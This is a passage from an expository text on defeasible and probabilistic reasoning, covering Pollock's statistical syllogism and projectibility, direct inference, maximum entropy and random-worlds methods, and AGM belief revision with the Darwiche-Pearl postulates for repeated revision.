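We might also try to repair the system by making every valid inference of classical logic a strict rule. Caminada and Amgoud warn that this adds too much, because classical logic derives every sentence from a contradiction. We could combine the two arguments about Nixon to conclude that it won't rain tomorrow, and so attack a good forecast of rain. The grounded set contains neither argument about Nixon, so it can't attack the combination, and we lose the forecast. Each preferred set contains one of the two and can use it to attack the combination, so the forecast survives. But Caminada had shown in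 2005 that even preferred sets can lose the forecast if both of the conflicting arguments rest on self-defeating ones.

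## Inferring single cases from statistics

Pollock claimed that all reasoning from probabilities rests on the statistical syllogism, the defeasible rule that lets us infer "Tweety flies" from "most birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". The higher the proportion of birds that fly, the stronger the reason.

Write prob(F/G) for the probability that a G is F. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, states the rule as follows:

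If F is projectible with respect to G, and r is greater than 0.5, then "c is a G, and prob(F/G) is at least r" is a defeasible reason to believe that c is F. The strength of the reason increases with r.

"Projectible" excludes certain artificial properties, which cause trouble described below.

Pollock's example is a newspaper report that George Bush is visiting Guatemala. We believe the report because we think that certain kinds of reports in certain kinds of newspapers are usually true, and that this is one of them. Here c is the report, G is the property of being a report of that kind, and F is the property of being true.

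The conclusion is that Bush is visiting Guatemala, not merely that he probably is. Pollock defended this step by pointing out that if prob(F/G) is high, people who reason this way will usually be right. Some critics asked why that should matter to someone who makes a particular inference only once. Pollock replied that "all cases are single cases."

### Subproperty defeat

Pollock uses an imaginary disease, Roderick's syndrome, to illustrate the main way to defeat such an inference. Of the people with a certain enzyme in their blood, 98 percent have the disease, but only 32 percent of those also undergoing radiation therapy do. The following numbers fit his percentages.

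| People with the enzyme | Number | Number with the disease | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergoing radiation therapy | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Not undergoing it | 975 | 972 | 99.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

Jerome has the enzyme, so we have a strong reason to believe that he has the disease. If we learn that he is undergoing radiation therapy, we lose that reason. Pollock calls this subproperty defeat. In general, learning that c is also H defeats the inference from "c is G" to "c is F" if prob(F/G&H) is lower than prob(F/G) and the properties are projectible.

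This is an undercutting defeater, as we can see by changing the 32 percent to 90 percent. If 90 percent of the people in Jerome's situation have the disease, his situation is no reason to think that he is healthy. But we still can't rely on the 98 percent figure, because it comes mostly from people who differ from Jerome in a way that affects the result. Pollock (1986) notes in *The Paradox of the Preface* that even a tiny drop defeats the original inference. We can then infer the same conclusion from the lower figure, which supports it slightly less strongly.

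No such replacement is available at 32 percent, because that is below one half. To infer that Jerome does not have the disease because 68 percent of people like him don't, we would have to use the statistical syllogism again, and "not having the disease" would have to be projectible too.

Pollock gives a similar example from mathematics. We trust a theorem in a topology textbook because its author is eminent. Then a reviewer reports an error early in chapter 5 that affects many later theorems, and ours is in that chapter. The theorem may well be true, but the author's reputation now gives us less reason to believe it.

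Subproperty defeat also blocks the inference that a penguin can fly, because flying is less common among penguins than among birds in general. This requires knowing how often penguins fly, but the rule about birds doesn't need a written exception. We can still infer that a penguin has wings, because we have no reason to think that wings are rarer among penguins than among other birds. Subproperty defeat can also cancel the presumption that Jon, the short Swede, is blond, which Lehmann and Magidor thought no added default could do correctly.

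### Projectibility and grue

Without a restriction on the properties we may use, the statistical syllogism would defeat itself. Suppose we know only that Jerome has the enzyme, and let F* be the following property:

having the disease and not being Jerome, or being Jerome and not having the disease.

For everyone except Jerome, being F* is the same as having the disease, so at least 979 of the 1,000 people with the enzyme are F*, whether or not Jerome is ill. The statistical syllogism then gives us a strong reason to believe that Jerome is F*. But Jerome can be F* only if he doesn't have the disease. We have arguments of almost equal strength for opposite conclusions, and we could construct a property like F* for any other case.

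F* resembles "grue", a word Nelson Goodman made famous in 1955 with a puzzle about induction. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but emeralds first examined after the date will be green if the first generalization holds and blue if the second does.

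A property is projectible, roughly, if we may extend it from observed cases to others. Green is projectible with respect to emeralds, but grue isn't. Philosophers had treated projectibility as a restriction on induction. Pollock, in *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), derives induction from the statistical syllogism and argues that induction inherits the restriction from the syllogism.

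Pollock, in *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), had already found another way to build opposing arguments, this time with coins. Suppose the probability that Jerome has the disease is 0.98, and someone is about to toss a fair coin six times. There are 64 possible sequences of heads and tails. For each sequence, consider the statement "Jerome doesn't have the disease, or the coin won't produce this sequence." It is false only if Jerome has the disease and the coin does produce the sequence, so its probability is

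1 − 0.98 × 1/64 ≈ 0.985.

Each of the 64 statements is thus more probable than "Jerome has the disease". But the coin has to produce one of the sequences, so together the statements entail that Jerome doesn't have the disease. With enough tosses, we can make the same argument against any conclusion whose probability is less than 1.

Adams's bound on uncertainty suggests a reply to the coin argument. Each of the 64 statements has an uncertainty of 0.98/64, and these add up to 0.98, so the premises guarantee only that their joint conclusion has a probability of at least 2 percent. Pollock couldn't use this reply, because he held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. It also doesn't help with F*, because that argument has a single uncertain premise, with a probability of about 98 percent.

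Pollock's solution was to restrict the rule to projectible properties. He argued that joining projectible properties with "and" gives another projectible property, but that negating one or joining several with "or" often doesn't. For example, suppose every robin we have examined can fly. Each is also "a robin or a toad", so if we could generalize about that class, we would have evidence that toads fly. Grue, F* and the 64 statements about the coin all contain an "or" of this kind.

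Pollock concluded that most properties are not projectible. In an earlier paper, *The Logic of Projectibility*, he applied the idea to a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second statement, yet it hardly seems to be evidence about ravens. Pollock answered that a generalization can be projectible when its contrapositive isn't.

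We can't define projectible properties as those whose definitions don't need an "or", because whether a definition needs one depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, so that bleen things are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would define green as "grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before it", so in that language green is the property whose definition needs an "or". In 2007, after more than three decades of work on the subject, Pollock wrote that the restriction to projectible properties was problematic "because no one has a good analysis of it."

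Goodman himself proposed preferring words that people have already used in successful predictions. This favors "green" over "grue", but makes good reasoning depend on the history of our language. Peter Gärdenfors later suggested that natural properties correspond to convex regions in a space of qualities, such as the space of colors. In a convex region, everything between two members is also a member. This fits Pollock's observations, because the overlap of two convex regions is always convex, while their union and the space outside a convex region often aren't. However, someone has to choose the dimensions of the space, and a speaker of the grue language could choose different ones.

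Some philosophers of science now doubt that there is a general criterion, and think that facts about the subject determine which generalizations are reasonable. We can learn the melting point of a pure element from one sample, but not that of wax, because waxes are mixtures that vary. This view describes scientific practice well, but gives little help to a program that doesn't yet have such facts. Whoever builds the program has to specify which properties it uses, much as McCarthy had to specify which predicates to minimize.

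### Direct inference and the two kinds of probability

The statistical syllogism produces a belief, but a doctor or an insurer often needs a probability for one person. In *Probabilities for AI*, Pollock (2009) gives the example of Herman, an adult man of Slavic descent whose doctor wants to know how likely he is to be lactose intolerant. Studies can provide the probability of lactose intolerance among such men in general, but that probability isn't about Herman or any other particular man.

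Pollock separates general probabilities, which relate one property to another, from single-case probabilities, which belong to particular propositions. He called them indefinite and definite, and later generic and singular. New information can change one without changing the other. Suppose 9 percent of cars of a certain make have defective door locks. If we inspect one car and find its lock defective, the probability for that car becomes 100 percent, but the general probability stays at 9 percent.

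General probabilities can also differ from actual frequencies. If someone flips a fair coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, but the general probability is one half. Pollock solved this by counting possible cases as well as actual ones. In his theory, prob(F/G) is a "nomic probability", the proportion of physically possible Gs that are F. We estimate it in the ordinary way, from samples.

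Direct inference derives the probability of a single case from a general probability. If c is a G and prob(F/G) = r, we may defeasibly conclude that the probability of c being F is r. Unlike the statistical syllogism, this works for any value of r, because the conclusion is itself a probability. Hans Reichenbach, who pioneered the theory, recommended using the narrowest class for which we have good figures, as insurers do. Suppose 20-year-old male drivers in Maryland have a 7 percent chance of an accident within a year. If we learn that one such driver has a girlfriend named Martha, we still use 7 percent for him. If we learn a fact that puts him in a narrower class with a different figure, subproperty defeat applies again and we use the new figure.

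Pollock argued that direct inference is not a separate basic rule, because it follows from the statistical syllogism:

1. He defined the single-case probability for the driver as a general probability for a very narrow class, which contains only this driver in the possible situations where everything we know is true.
2. Nobody can take a sample from that class, but it is a subclass of young male drivers in Maryland.
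3. Most subclasses of a large class contain nearly the same proportion of Fs as the whole class. If 700 of 10,000 drivers have accidents, then in about 95 percent of all possible subsets of the 10,000, the proportion is between 6.5 and 7.5 percent.
4. By the statistical syllogism, we may therefore expect the proportion in the narrow class to be about 7 percent too.

The weak point is the comparison between step 3 and step 1. A typical subset of 10,000 drivers contains about 5,000 of them, selected without regard to their characteristics, whereas the class we care about concerns one person with a particular history. Pollock granted that the classes that interest us are highly structured and that logic doesn't guarantee that they aren't exceptions, but he thought we may presume they aren't until we have a reason to think otherwise. This is mathematically equivalent to presuming that the driver's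 other characteristics are independent of his having an accident.

### Bayesian priors and sparse knowledge

Bayesians, who usually treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can object that none of these rules is necessary. A Bayesian begins with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the relevant propositions before any evidence arrives. After the Bayesian learns evidence E, the new probability for A is the prior value of P(A | E), where E includes everything learned. In Jerome's case, E includes both the enzyme and the therapy, so the Bayesian needs no rule that prefers the narrower class. F* causes no trouble either, because if the probability that Jerome has the disease is 98 percent, the probability that he is F* is 2 percent.

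The Bayesian account also distinguishes how probable a conclusion is from whether the evidence has made it more probable, which the statistical syllogism does not. Suppose one man in 10,000 has a rare disease, and a test for it is wrong once in 1,000 times, for the sick and the healthy alike. Of a million men, about 100 have the disease and test positive, while about 1,000 are healthy and test positive. About 91 percent of the men who test positive are therefore healthy. By the statistical syllogism, testing positive is a strong reason for a man to believe he is healthy, which sounds absurd. Bayesians can say that he is still probably healthy, but that the test has raised the probability of disease from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. Pollock's rules support a similar conclusion, because the test result defeats the stronger inference from the 99.99 percent of all men who are healthy. But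 they don't determine whether the result counts for or against the disease.

Pollock replied that no real reasoner has a complete prior distribution. A complete distribution over n simple propositions needs a probability for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of truth and falsity, apart from one that the others determine. For just 300 propositions, that is about 10⁹⁰ probabilities. Pollock cites estimates that the universe contains between 10⁸⁰ and 10⁸⁵ elementary particles.

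We also cannot calculate the missing probabilities from the few we know. If P has a probability of 0.7 and Q a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Pollock called this shortage the problem of sparse probability knowledge.

Pollock illustrated it with a table of 300 numbered blocks, half of them greasy. Pressing a button costs two dollars and makes a robot arm try to remove one block. Each success earns 100 dollars. The arm always succeeds with a dry block and seldom with a greasy one. We may press buttons 300 times, and we can pay a dollar to look at the table. Most people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. Pollock reported in 2006 that most existing AI planning programs couldn't even represent the problem, because the chance of removing a block might depend on which other blocks were still on the table.

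Bayesians usually address this problem with a Bayesian network, which stores only the probabilities needed to describe how propositions depend on each other. If all 300 propositions were independent, 300 numbers would be enough. Pollock answered that this saves memory but that we still have to find out which propositions are independent. He added that finding out would require all 2³⁰⁰ probabilities, which is too strong, since we can often judge from what we know about causes that two things are unrelated. In the blocks problem, a few numbers determine the whole distribution once we assume that the blocks don't affect each other. That assumption is itself defeasible, since we would withdraw it if we learned that two of the blocks were glued together.

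A real reasoner therefore needs defaults to supply most of the priors, but the number of probabilities required doesn't refute Bayesian updating. Thorn's *Defeasible Conditionalization* combines the two approaches by letting a reasoner update on part of the evidence, subject to defeat, when the prior needed for all the evidence is missing. Suppose the prior probability of a is 0.1 given b, and 0.9 given both b and c. A reasoner who knows b and c has a defeasible reason for each figure, but the 0.9 defeats the 0.1 because it uses more of the evidence. If the priors are complete, the method gives the same results as ordinary Bayesian updating. Thorn also suggests that a reasoner could build direct inference into the priors by choosing them to match known frequencies.

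## Maximum entropy and the assumption of independence

A reasoner who knows a few probabilities but needs many more has to fill in the rest. One policy is to assume nothing beyond what is known, so that the missing probabilities favor no possibility without a reason. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this policy calculable with the principle of maximum entropy, under which we choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what we know.

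### From 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.42

Suppose 70 percent of the buildings in a town are grey and 60 percent have more than one storey. We want to know what proportion are both. If we call it x, the proportions of the four kinds of building are:

| | More than one storey | One storey |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | x | 0.7 − x |
| Not grey | 0.6 − x | x − 0.3 |

As we saw earlier with the same two figures, probability theory alone tells us only that x lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

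The entropy of a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. It is zero if one possibility is certain, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, if n possibilities are equally probable. For the buildings, it depends on x as follows.

| x | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.089 | 1.280 | 1.284 | 1.221 | 0.898 |

To find the exact maximum, we set the derivative of H to zero, which gives

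x(x − 0.3) = (0.7 − x)(0.6 − x).

The x² terms cancel, leaving x = 0.42. This is 0.7 × 0.6, the value we would get if we assumed that color and height are independent. The same calculation with P(A) = a and P(B) = b gives ab, so independence follows from choosing the most spread-out distribution, without our having to assume it.

The answer is unique because entropy is strictly concave: a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two distributions tied for the maximum, an equal mixture of them would also have the known proportions but more entropy than either. The principle also applies to continuous quantities. If we know only a quantity's mean and variance, the maximum entropy distribution is the bell-shaped Gaussian, a common approximation in work on neural networks.

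### Adding a constraint

If we learn that at least 40 percent of the buildings are both grey and multi-storey, the estimate stays at 0.42, which already satisfies the new constraint. If we learn that at least half are, the estimate rises only to 0.5.

A link between the two properties can also change the estimate. In an example from Pollock, the building code allows only commercial buildings to be grey, and only commercial buildings to have more than one storey. Suppose 80 percent of the buildings are commercial. Then 0.7/0.8 = 87.5 percent of the commercial buildings are grey, and 0.6/0.8 = 75 percent have more than one storey. Maximizing entropy now makes color and height independent among the commercial buildings, so

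P(grey and multi-storey) = 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.75 = 0.525.

The estimate has risen from 42 to 52.5 percent, although the original figures are still correct. Pollock used the example to show that we can't assume independence wherever it seems plausible. Color and height can't be independent both among all the buildings and among the commercial ones unless every building is commercial, even though the two assumptions seem equally plausible.

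Maximum entropy doesn't always produce independence, even when nothing links the properties. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) consider a population of animals in which 10 percent are birds and 20 percent of the birds are black. If being black were independent of being a bird, 20 percent of all animals would be black. But we know nothing about the color of the other animals, so maximum entropy makes half of them black, and the proportion of all animals that are black is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. In *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Grosof (2013) proposes the more direct default of assuming as much conditional independence as possible, and formalizes it with pointwise circumscription.

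### Counting worlds

The case for maximum entropy doesn't have to rest on the idea that entropy measures information. We can also count. Suppose the town has N buildings, and call each way of deciding which are grey and which have more than one storey a world. The number of worlds in which the four kinds have proportions p₁ to p₄ is

N! / [(p₁N)! (p₂N)! (p₃N)! (p₄N)!],

which grows roughly as e^(NH). A small difference in entropy therefore makes an enormous difference to the number of worlds. With 100 buildings, about 500 times as many worlds have an overlap of 42 percent as have one of 50 percent. With 1,000 buildings, the ratio is more than 10²⁷. With 10,000 buildings, the overlap is between 41.5 and 42.5 percent in more than 95 percent of the worlds that fit the two known figures. Almost all large worlds that fit what we know look alike, so if we treat them as equally probable, we can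 be nearly certain of being close to 0.42.

The random-worlds method of Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller applies this idea to a whole body of knowledge, which may include statistics, strict rules, defaults and facts about individuals. Write KB for that knowledge. For a fixed number of individuals N, the probability of a sentence φ is the fraction of the worlds fitting KB in which φ is true. We rarely know N, so the method takes a limit:

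Pr(φ | KB) = lim(τ→0) lim(N→∞) [worlds where φ and KB are true] / [worlds where KB is true].

Here τ is a tolerance for the statistics in KB. Without it, "80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. "Birds fly" becomes "the proportion of birds that fly is within τ of 1".

*Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* shows in detail that when every predicate applies to one individual at a time, like "bird" or "grey", the proportions in nearly all large worlds are close to those with maximum entropy. The random-worlds method also covers relations between individuals, such as "Eric infected Tom", but maximum entropy probably can't be extended to them.

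Bacchus and colleagues prove that if two bodies of information share no vocabulary except an individual's name, their conclusions about that individual are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose Eric is a hospital patient with jaundice, 80 percent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and 40 percent of hospital patients are over 60. Then the probability that Eric has hepatitis and is over 60 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

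### Pollock's license to assume independence

Pollock observed that people who work with probabilities assume independence almost everywhere, often apologetically, and he thought they had no need to apologize. His argument also begins with counting. If someone is about to pick a subset of a set of ten million objects, we can guess that it will have about five million members and almost certainly be right, because 99 percent of all subsets are within about 0.08 percent of that size.

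His independence theorem concerns three subsets X, Y and Z of a large finite set U. Suppose a proportion r of Z is in X, and a proportion s of Z is in Y. Then in nearly all such triples, the proportion of Z in both X and Y is close to r × s. For any margin of error, the share of these triples that fall within it approaches 1 as U grows. The proof counts the ways to divide U into the eight regions that three subsets create, and finds the region sizes that can occur in the most ways.

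Pollock then turns the theorem into a rule of defeasible inference:

1. He extends the result from large finite sets to infinite ones, where the share of triples close to r × s is exactly 1.
2. He applies the result to properties, since he defines general probabilities as proportions of possible cases. If prob(A/C) = r and prob(B/C) = s, the probability is 1 that prob(A&B/C) is as close as we like to r × s.
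3. By the statistical syllogism, the two known probabilities are therefore a defeasible reason to believe that prob(A&B/C) = r × s.

The building code provides an undercutting defeater. Once we know that grey buildings and multi-storey buildings are all commercial, a theorem that takes this into account replaces the original one, and the new estimate is r × s divided by the proportion of commercial buildings, or 0.525 again. Such a defeater requires a specific class, like the commercial buildings, that we have picked out in some way other than by combining the two properties. The class of things that are "grey or multi-storey" contains everything grey and everything multi-storey, but it doesn't qualify, because a class like this exists for any two properties and so its existence is no evidence about how these two are related.

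Pollock often heard the objection that he must have tacitly assumed a uniform distribution. He answered, "I gave the proof. Where is the gap supposed to be?" The theorem counts the members of finite sets, where the notions of distribution and independence do not apply.

This reply defends the theorem but not the inference. To apply the theorem to color and height, we have to treat them as a typical pair of subsets, where "typical" means that every subset gets equal weight. Pollock introduces this equal weighting at the third step, when he assumes without argument that the statistical syllogism applies. The same kind of counting implies that, for any F and G, we should expect half of all Gs to be F. Pollock admitted that this rule is nearly always defeated in practice, because we usually ask about F and G only when we suspect a connection between them, and people may often ask about "A and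 B" for the same reason.

He had a better answer to the worry that the cases we care about are unusual. He argued that most exceptions to one of his rules are cases that another of the rules would lead us to expect, as with the building code. Independence is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who looks for connections, though it is riskier for someone who has no way of noticing them.

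### Penguins keep their wings

Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl applied the principle to defaults in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990). They read "if A, normally B" as the constraint P(B | A) ≥ 1 − ε, chose the distribution with maximum entropy among those satisfying all the constraints, and let ε shrink toward zero. A conclusion follows if its conditional probability approaches 1 in this distribution, whereas Adams's reading of defaults requires this in every distribution that satisfies the constraints.

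They showed that each default then has a whole-number weight. The cost of a state is the sum of the weights of the defaults it breaks, and its probability shrinks roughly as ε raised to that cost. The defaults about Tweety, with wings included, are:

1. Birds fly.
2. Birds have wings.
3. Penguins are birds.
4. Penguins don't fly.

A default is satisfied when the defaults violated by its most normal exception have a total weight one higher than those violated by the most normal case that conforms to it. A bird can fly and have wings without violating any default, so the first two defaults have weight 1. But the most normal penguin, a winged bird that can't fly, violates "birds fly", which gives it a total weight of 1. The most normal exception to either of the penguin defaults must therefore have a total weight of 2, so each of those defaults has weight 2.

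| Penguin | Defaults broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Winged bird, doesn't fly | 1 | 1 |
| Wingless bird, doesn't fly | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Winged bird, flies | 4 | 2 |
| Wingless bird, flies | 2, 4 | 3 |
| Not a bird, doesn't fly | 3 | 2 |
| Not a bird, flies | 3, 4 | 4 |

The penguin with the lowest total penalty has wings and doesn't fly, so we conclude both about penguins. This avoids the drowning problem, because every broken default adds to the penalty, not just the highest-ranked one. Green birds still fly, as in rational closure.

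Bacchus and colleagues proved that the random-worlds method gives the same conclusions as maximum entropy if all the defaults have the same tolerance. The thesis *Default reasoning using maximum entropy and variable strength defaults* drops that condition by allowing defaults of different strengths, and argues that maximum entropy should serve as a general theory of default reasoning.

The conclusions depend on how we divide information into rules. Suppose Anne and Bob each normally stay away from parties. If we hear that at least one of them came to a party, we conclude that only one did, because two arrivals break two defaults. But if we write a single default, "normally neither comes", one arrival breaks it just as two do, and we can't conclude anything about the other person. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic. Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that the difference may be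 useful, since separate rules can indicate that two properties are independent. This is a reasonable convention, but whoever writes the rules has to know about it.

### Dependence on language

The probabilities we get from maximum entropy also depend on which possibilities our language distinguishes. If "white" is our only color word and we know nothing else about an object, the probability that it is white is 1/2. If we divide "not white" into "red" and "blue", the probability falls to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object.

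The independence estimate has the same weakness. If we divide grey buildings into light and dark grey, the estimate for grey multi-storey buildings stays at 0.42, because the division affects multi-storey and low buildings equally. But if we divide only the grey multi-storey buildings, into "towers" and "blocks", maximizing entropy over the five resulting kinds raises the estimate to about 0.455.

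Bacchus and colleagues offer several replies. One is that dependence on vocabulary is almost unavoidable, because Halpern and Koller proved in 1995 that essentially no interesting method of going beyond deduction is independent of the language in their sense. Another is that a vocabulary carries information about which distinctions matter, much as Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people had used it successfully. They also point out that some answers are more stable than others. If half of all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, the probability that Tweety flies is 1/2 whether our basic words are "bird" and "flies" or "bird" and "flying bird". The same change of vocabulary raises the probability that an unknown individual, Opus, is a bird from 1/2 to 2/3. The answer about Tweety is stable because our knowledge determines it, whereas we know almost nothing about Opus. These replies make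 the dependence more acceptable, but they don't provide a way to choose a vocabulary.

The random-worlds method also has difficulty learning from samples. Suppose 90 percent of the birds in a sample fly, and Tweety is a bird outside the sample. The probability that Tweety flies should be about 0.9, but the method gives 1/2 because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated populations. A variant called random propensities assumes that birds share an unknown tendency to fly, so a sample provides evidence of that tendency. But this variant generalizes too readily, and "all giraffes are tall" leads to the conclusion that almost everything is tall.

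### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen raised another objection in 1981 with the example of Private Judy Benjamin, who is lost in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area, and she gives a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know which territory she is in, but that if she is in Red territory, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area.

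Maximizing entropy subject to the officer's figure lowers the probability of Red from 0.5 to about 0.467, even though the figure seems to tell Judy nothing about whether she is in Red territory. An uneven split between the two Red areas has less entropy than an even one, so moving some probability to Blue, where the split is still even, increases the total entropy. Any figure other than 1/2 would lower the probability of Red. Judy could therefore predict the fall before hearing the figure, which is hard to accept as a response to evidence.

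The best reply is that the calculation ignores Judy's knowledge of how she got the figure. If the officer was equally likely to send this message wherever Judy was, the message is no evidence for either territory, and ordinary conditioning on it leaves the probability of Red at 1/2. Reasoning only from what we know also requires using all of it. But this reply requires a model of how each piece of information reaches us, and much of the appeal of maximum entropy was that a list of constraints seemed to be enough.

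### Causes and effects

A similar problem arises with causes. Suppose someone tosses two coins, and a bell then rings or stays silent. Maximum entropy treats the eight possible combinations as equally likely, so the probability of two heads is 1/4. If we then learn that two heads always make the bell ring, we can rule out the combination of two heads and silence. Only one of the remaining seven combinations has two heads, so maximum entropy lowers the probability of two heads to 1/7. But the coins control the bell, so learning how it works shouldn't change the probability of two heads.

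Goldszmidt and colleagues called this failure to respond to causal information the main weakness of their approach, and acknowledged that it prevents them from handling the Yale shooting problem properly. Bacchus and colleagues reply that the representation is at fault. They cite work by Daniel Hunter, and their own later work, where a better representation gives the right answers, including for the shooting problem. In the bell example, we can describe separately how the coins land and how the bell would respond to each result. The statement "two heads would make it ring" then restricts only the bell's responses, so the probability of two heads stays at 1/4.

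This works, but someone has to supply the direction of causation, as in the causal repairs to circumscription. Goldszmidt and Pearl later developed a formalism that covers both causal models and defaults of different firmness, in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996).

### The cost of computing it

A complete probability distribution quickly becomes too large to write down. Goldszmidt and colleagues avoid this for defaults by storing one weight per rule. If each default can be broken without breaking any of the others, as in the penguin example, a simple procedure finds the weights in no more steps than there are rules, though a step may require a hard search. Checking a conclusion against the weights is NP-complete, even for a restricted class of rules that are easy to reason with in ordinary logic. Computing random-worlds probabilities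 is in general even harder than deciding what follows in first-order logic, which is itself undecidable.

Defenders can reply that first-order logic is useful despite being undecidable, and that we need to compute the weights only once to answer any number of questions. Many practical problems also involve only properties of single individuals, such as symptoms and diseases, and methods for maximizing entropy often work well on these problems. In the easiest case, we know only the separate probabilities of n properties. The distribution with maximum entropy then makes them all independent, so we can find the probability of any combination by multiplying.

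## Belief revision

The central question in belief revision is how a person's beliefs should change when they learn something new, especially if it contradicts an old belief. This was the difficulty in the Judy Benjamin example, where it was unclear how Judy should change her beliefs when the officer's message arrived.

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM, after their initials. Programmers had already been developing ways to update databases, and the philosopher Isaac Levi had posed many of the main problems in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes.

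### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM, a person's beliefs form a belief set K, which contains all its own logical consequences. It can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + A, adds A and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ A, removes A, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer implies A.
- Revision, K * A, adds A and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

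The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

K * A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A.

In words, we first make room for A by giving up its negation, and then add A.

*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) gives the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday, and believes that weather forecasts are always reliable. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days. Her old beliefs implied that there would be no such forecast, so she has to contract by that implied belief before she can add the new one. To do this, she has to give up either her belief that Wednesday will be sunny or her belief that forecasts are always reliable. She can keep her belief about Tuesday.

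Logic alone doesn't determine which belief Sophia should give up. AGM therefore assume that she holds some beliefs more firmly than others, an ordering that Gärdenfors called entrenchment. If her belief that Wednesday will be sunny is the least entrenched, she gives it up and expects rain on both days.

AGM also proposed postulates that any reasonable revision should satisfy:

1. K * A contains all its own logical consequences.
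2. K * A contains A. (This is the success postulate.)
3. K * A contains nothing that doesn't follow from K and A together.
4. If A is consistent with K, then K * A contains everything that follows from K and A together.
5. K * A is consistent, unless A is itself a contradiction.
6. If A and B are logically equivalent, then K * A and K * B are the same.
7. K * (A ∧ B) contains nothing that doesn't follow from K * A and B together.
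8. If B is consistent with K * A, then K * (A ∧ B) contains everything that follows from K * A and B together.

In Sophia's case, the second postulate requires her to believe that the forecast predicts rain, and the fifth prevents her from also keeping all her old beliefs. But when a new fact contradicts a reasoner's beliefs, the postulates allow the reasoner to forget everything except that fact and its consequences.

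### Ranked worlds and default consequence

In 1988 Adam Grove gave a simple model of the postulates, in which all the ways the world might be are ranked by plausibility. We believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. When we learn A, we discard the worlds where A is false and believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds that remain. Grove proved that a revision operation satisfies the eight postulates exactly when each belief set has a ranking of worlds that produces its revisions in this way.

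The earlier ranked model for birds and penguins can serve as an example if we read its states as possibilities for Tweety, an animal we haven't yet seen. If we learn that Tweety is a bird, we come to believe that it flies, and if we learn that it is a penguin, we come to believe that it doesn't.

Makinson and Gärdenfors turned this resemblance into a translation in 1991. For a fixed belief set K,

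A |~ B if and only if B is in K * A.

B follows by default from A if we would believe B after revising our beliefs by A. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, show that if a revision operation satisfies the AGM postulates, the resulting consequence relation obeys the core rules of system P and rational monotonicity. The eighth postulate translates into rational monotonicity, so anyone who rejects that rule must also reject the postulate.

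The translation gives a separate consequence relation for each belief set K, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so two people with different beliefs can draw different default conclusions from the same premise. It also holds K fixed, whereas a theory of belief change should cover changes to K.

### The second revision

On Tuesday, to Sophia's surprise, the sun shines. She now has to give up either her belief that the forecast predicted rain (she may have misheard it) or her belief that forecasts are reliable. The entrenchment ordering she used for the first revision ranked her old beliefs, and AGM provide no rule for updating it.

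The postulates leave this gap because each one concerns revisions of a single belief set. They do imply that if B is consistent with K * A, learning A and then B gives the same result as learning both at once. But if B contradicts K * A, as in Sophia's case, they place almost no limits on how the result of the second revision depends on the result of the first.

Freund and Lehmann considered closing the gap with a drastic postulate, under which our beliefs after learning something that contradicts them depend only on what we learned, not on what we believed before. They argued that this was the right postulate to add to the AGM framework, and that the framework was therefore the wrong one for studying repeated revision.

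Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four weaker postulates for revising beliefs when we learn A and then B, and published the final version in 1997.

1. If B implies A, the result is the same as learning B alone.
2. If B implies that A is false, the result is again the same as learning B alone.
3. If learning B alone would make us believe A, we also believe A after learning A and then B.
4. If learning B alone wouldn't make us reject A, we don't reject A after learning A and then B.

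In Grove's model, learning A preserves the plausibility order among the A-worlds and among the other worlds. It can only make A-worlds more plausible relative to the others.

Suppose we believe a strange animal is a red bird, and would still think it was red if it turned out to be a mammal. An expert tells us it is a mammal, so we believe it is a red mammal. The expert then admits a mistake and says it is a bird after all. The AGM postulates allow us to conclude that it isn't red, although nobody has said anything about its color. Under Darwiche and Pearl's second postulate, we must believe what we would have believed if the expert had told us only that it was a bird, so we return to believing it is a red bird.

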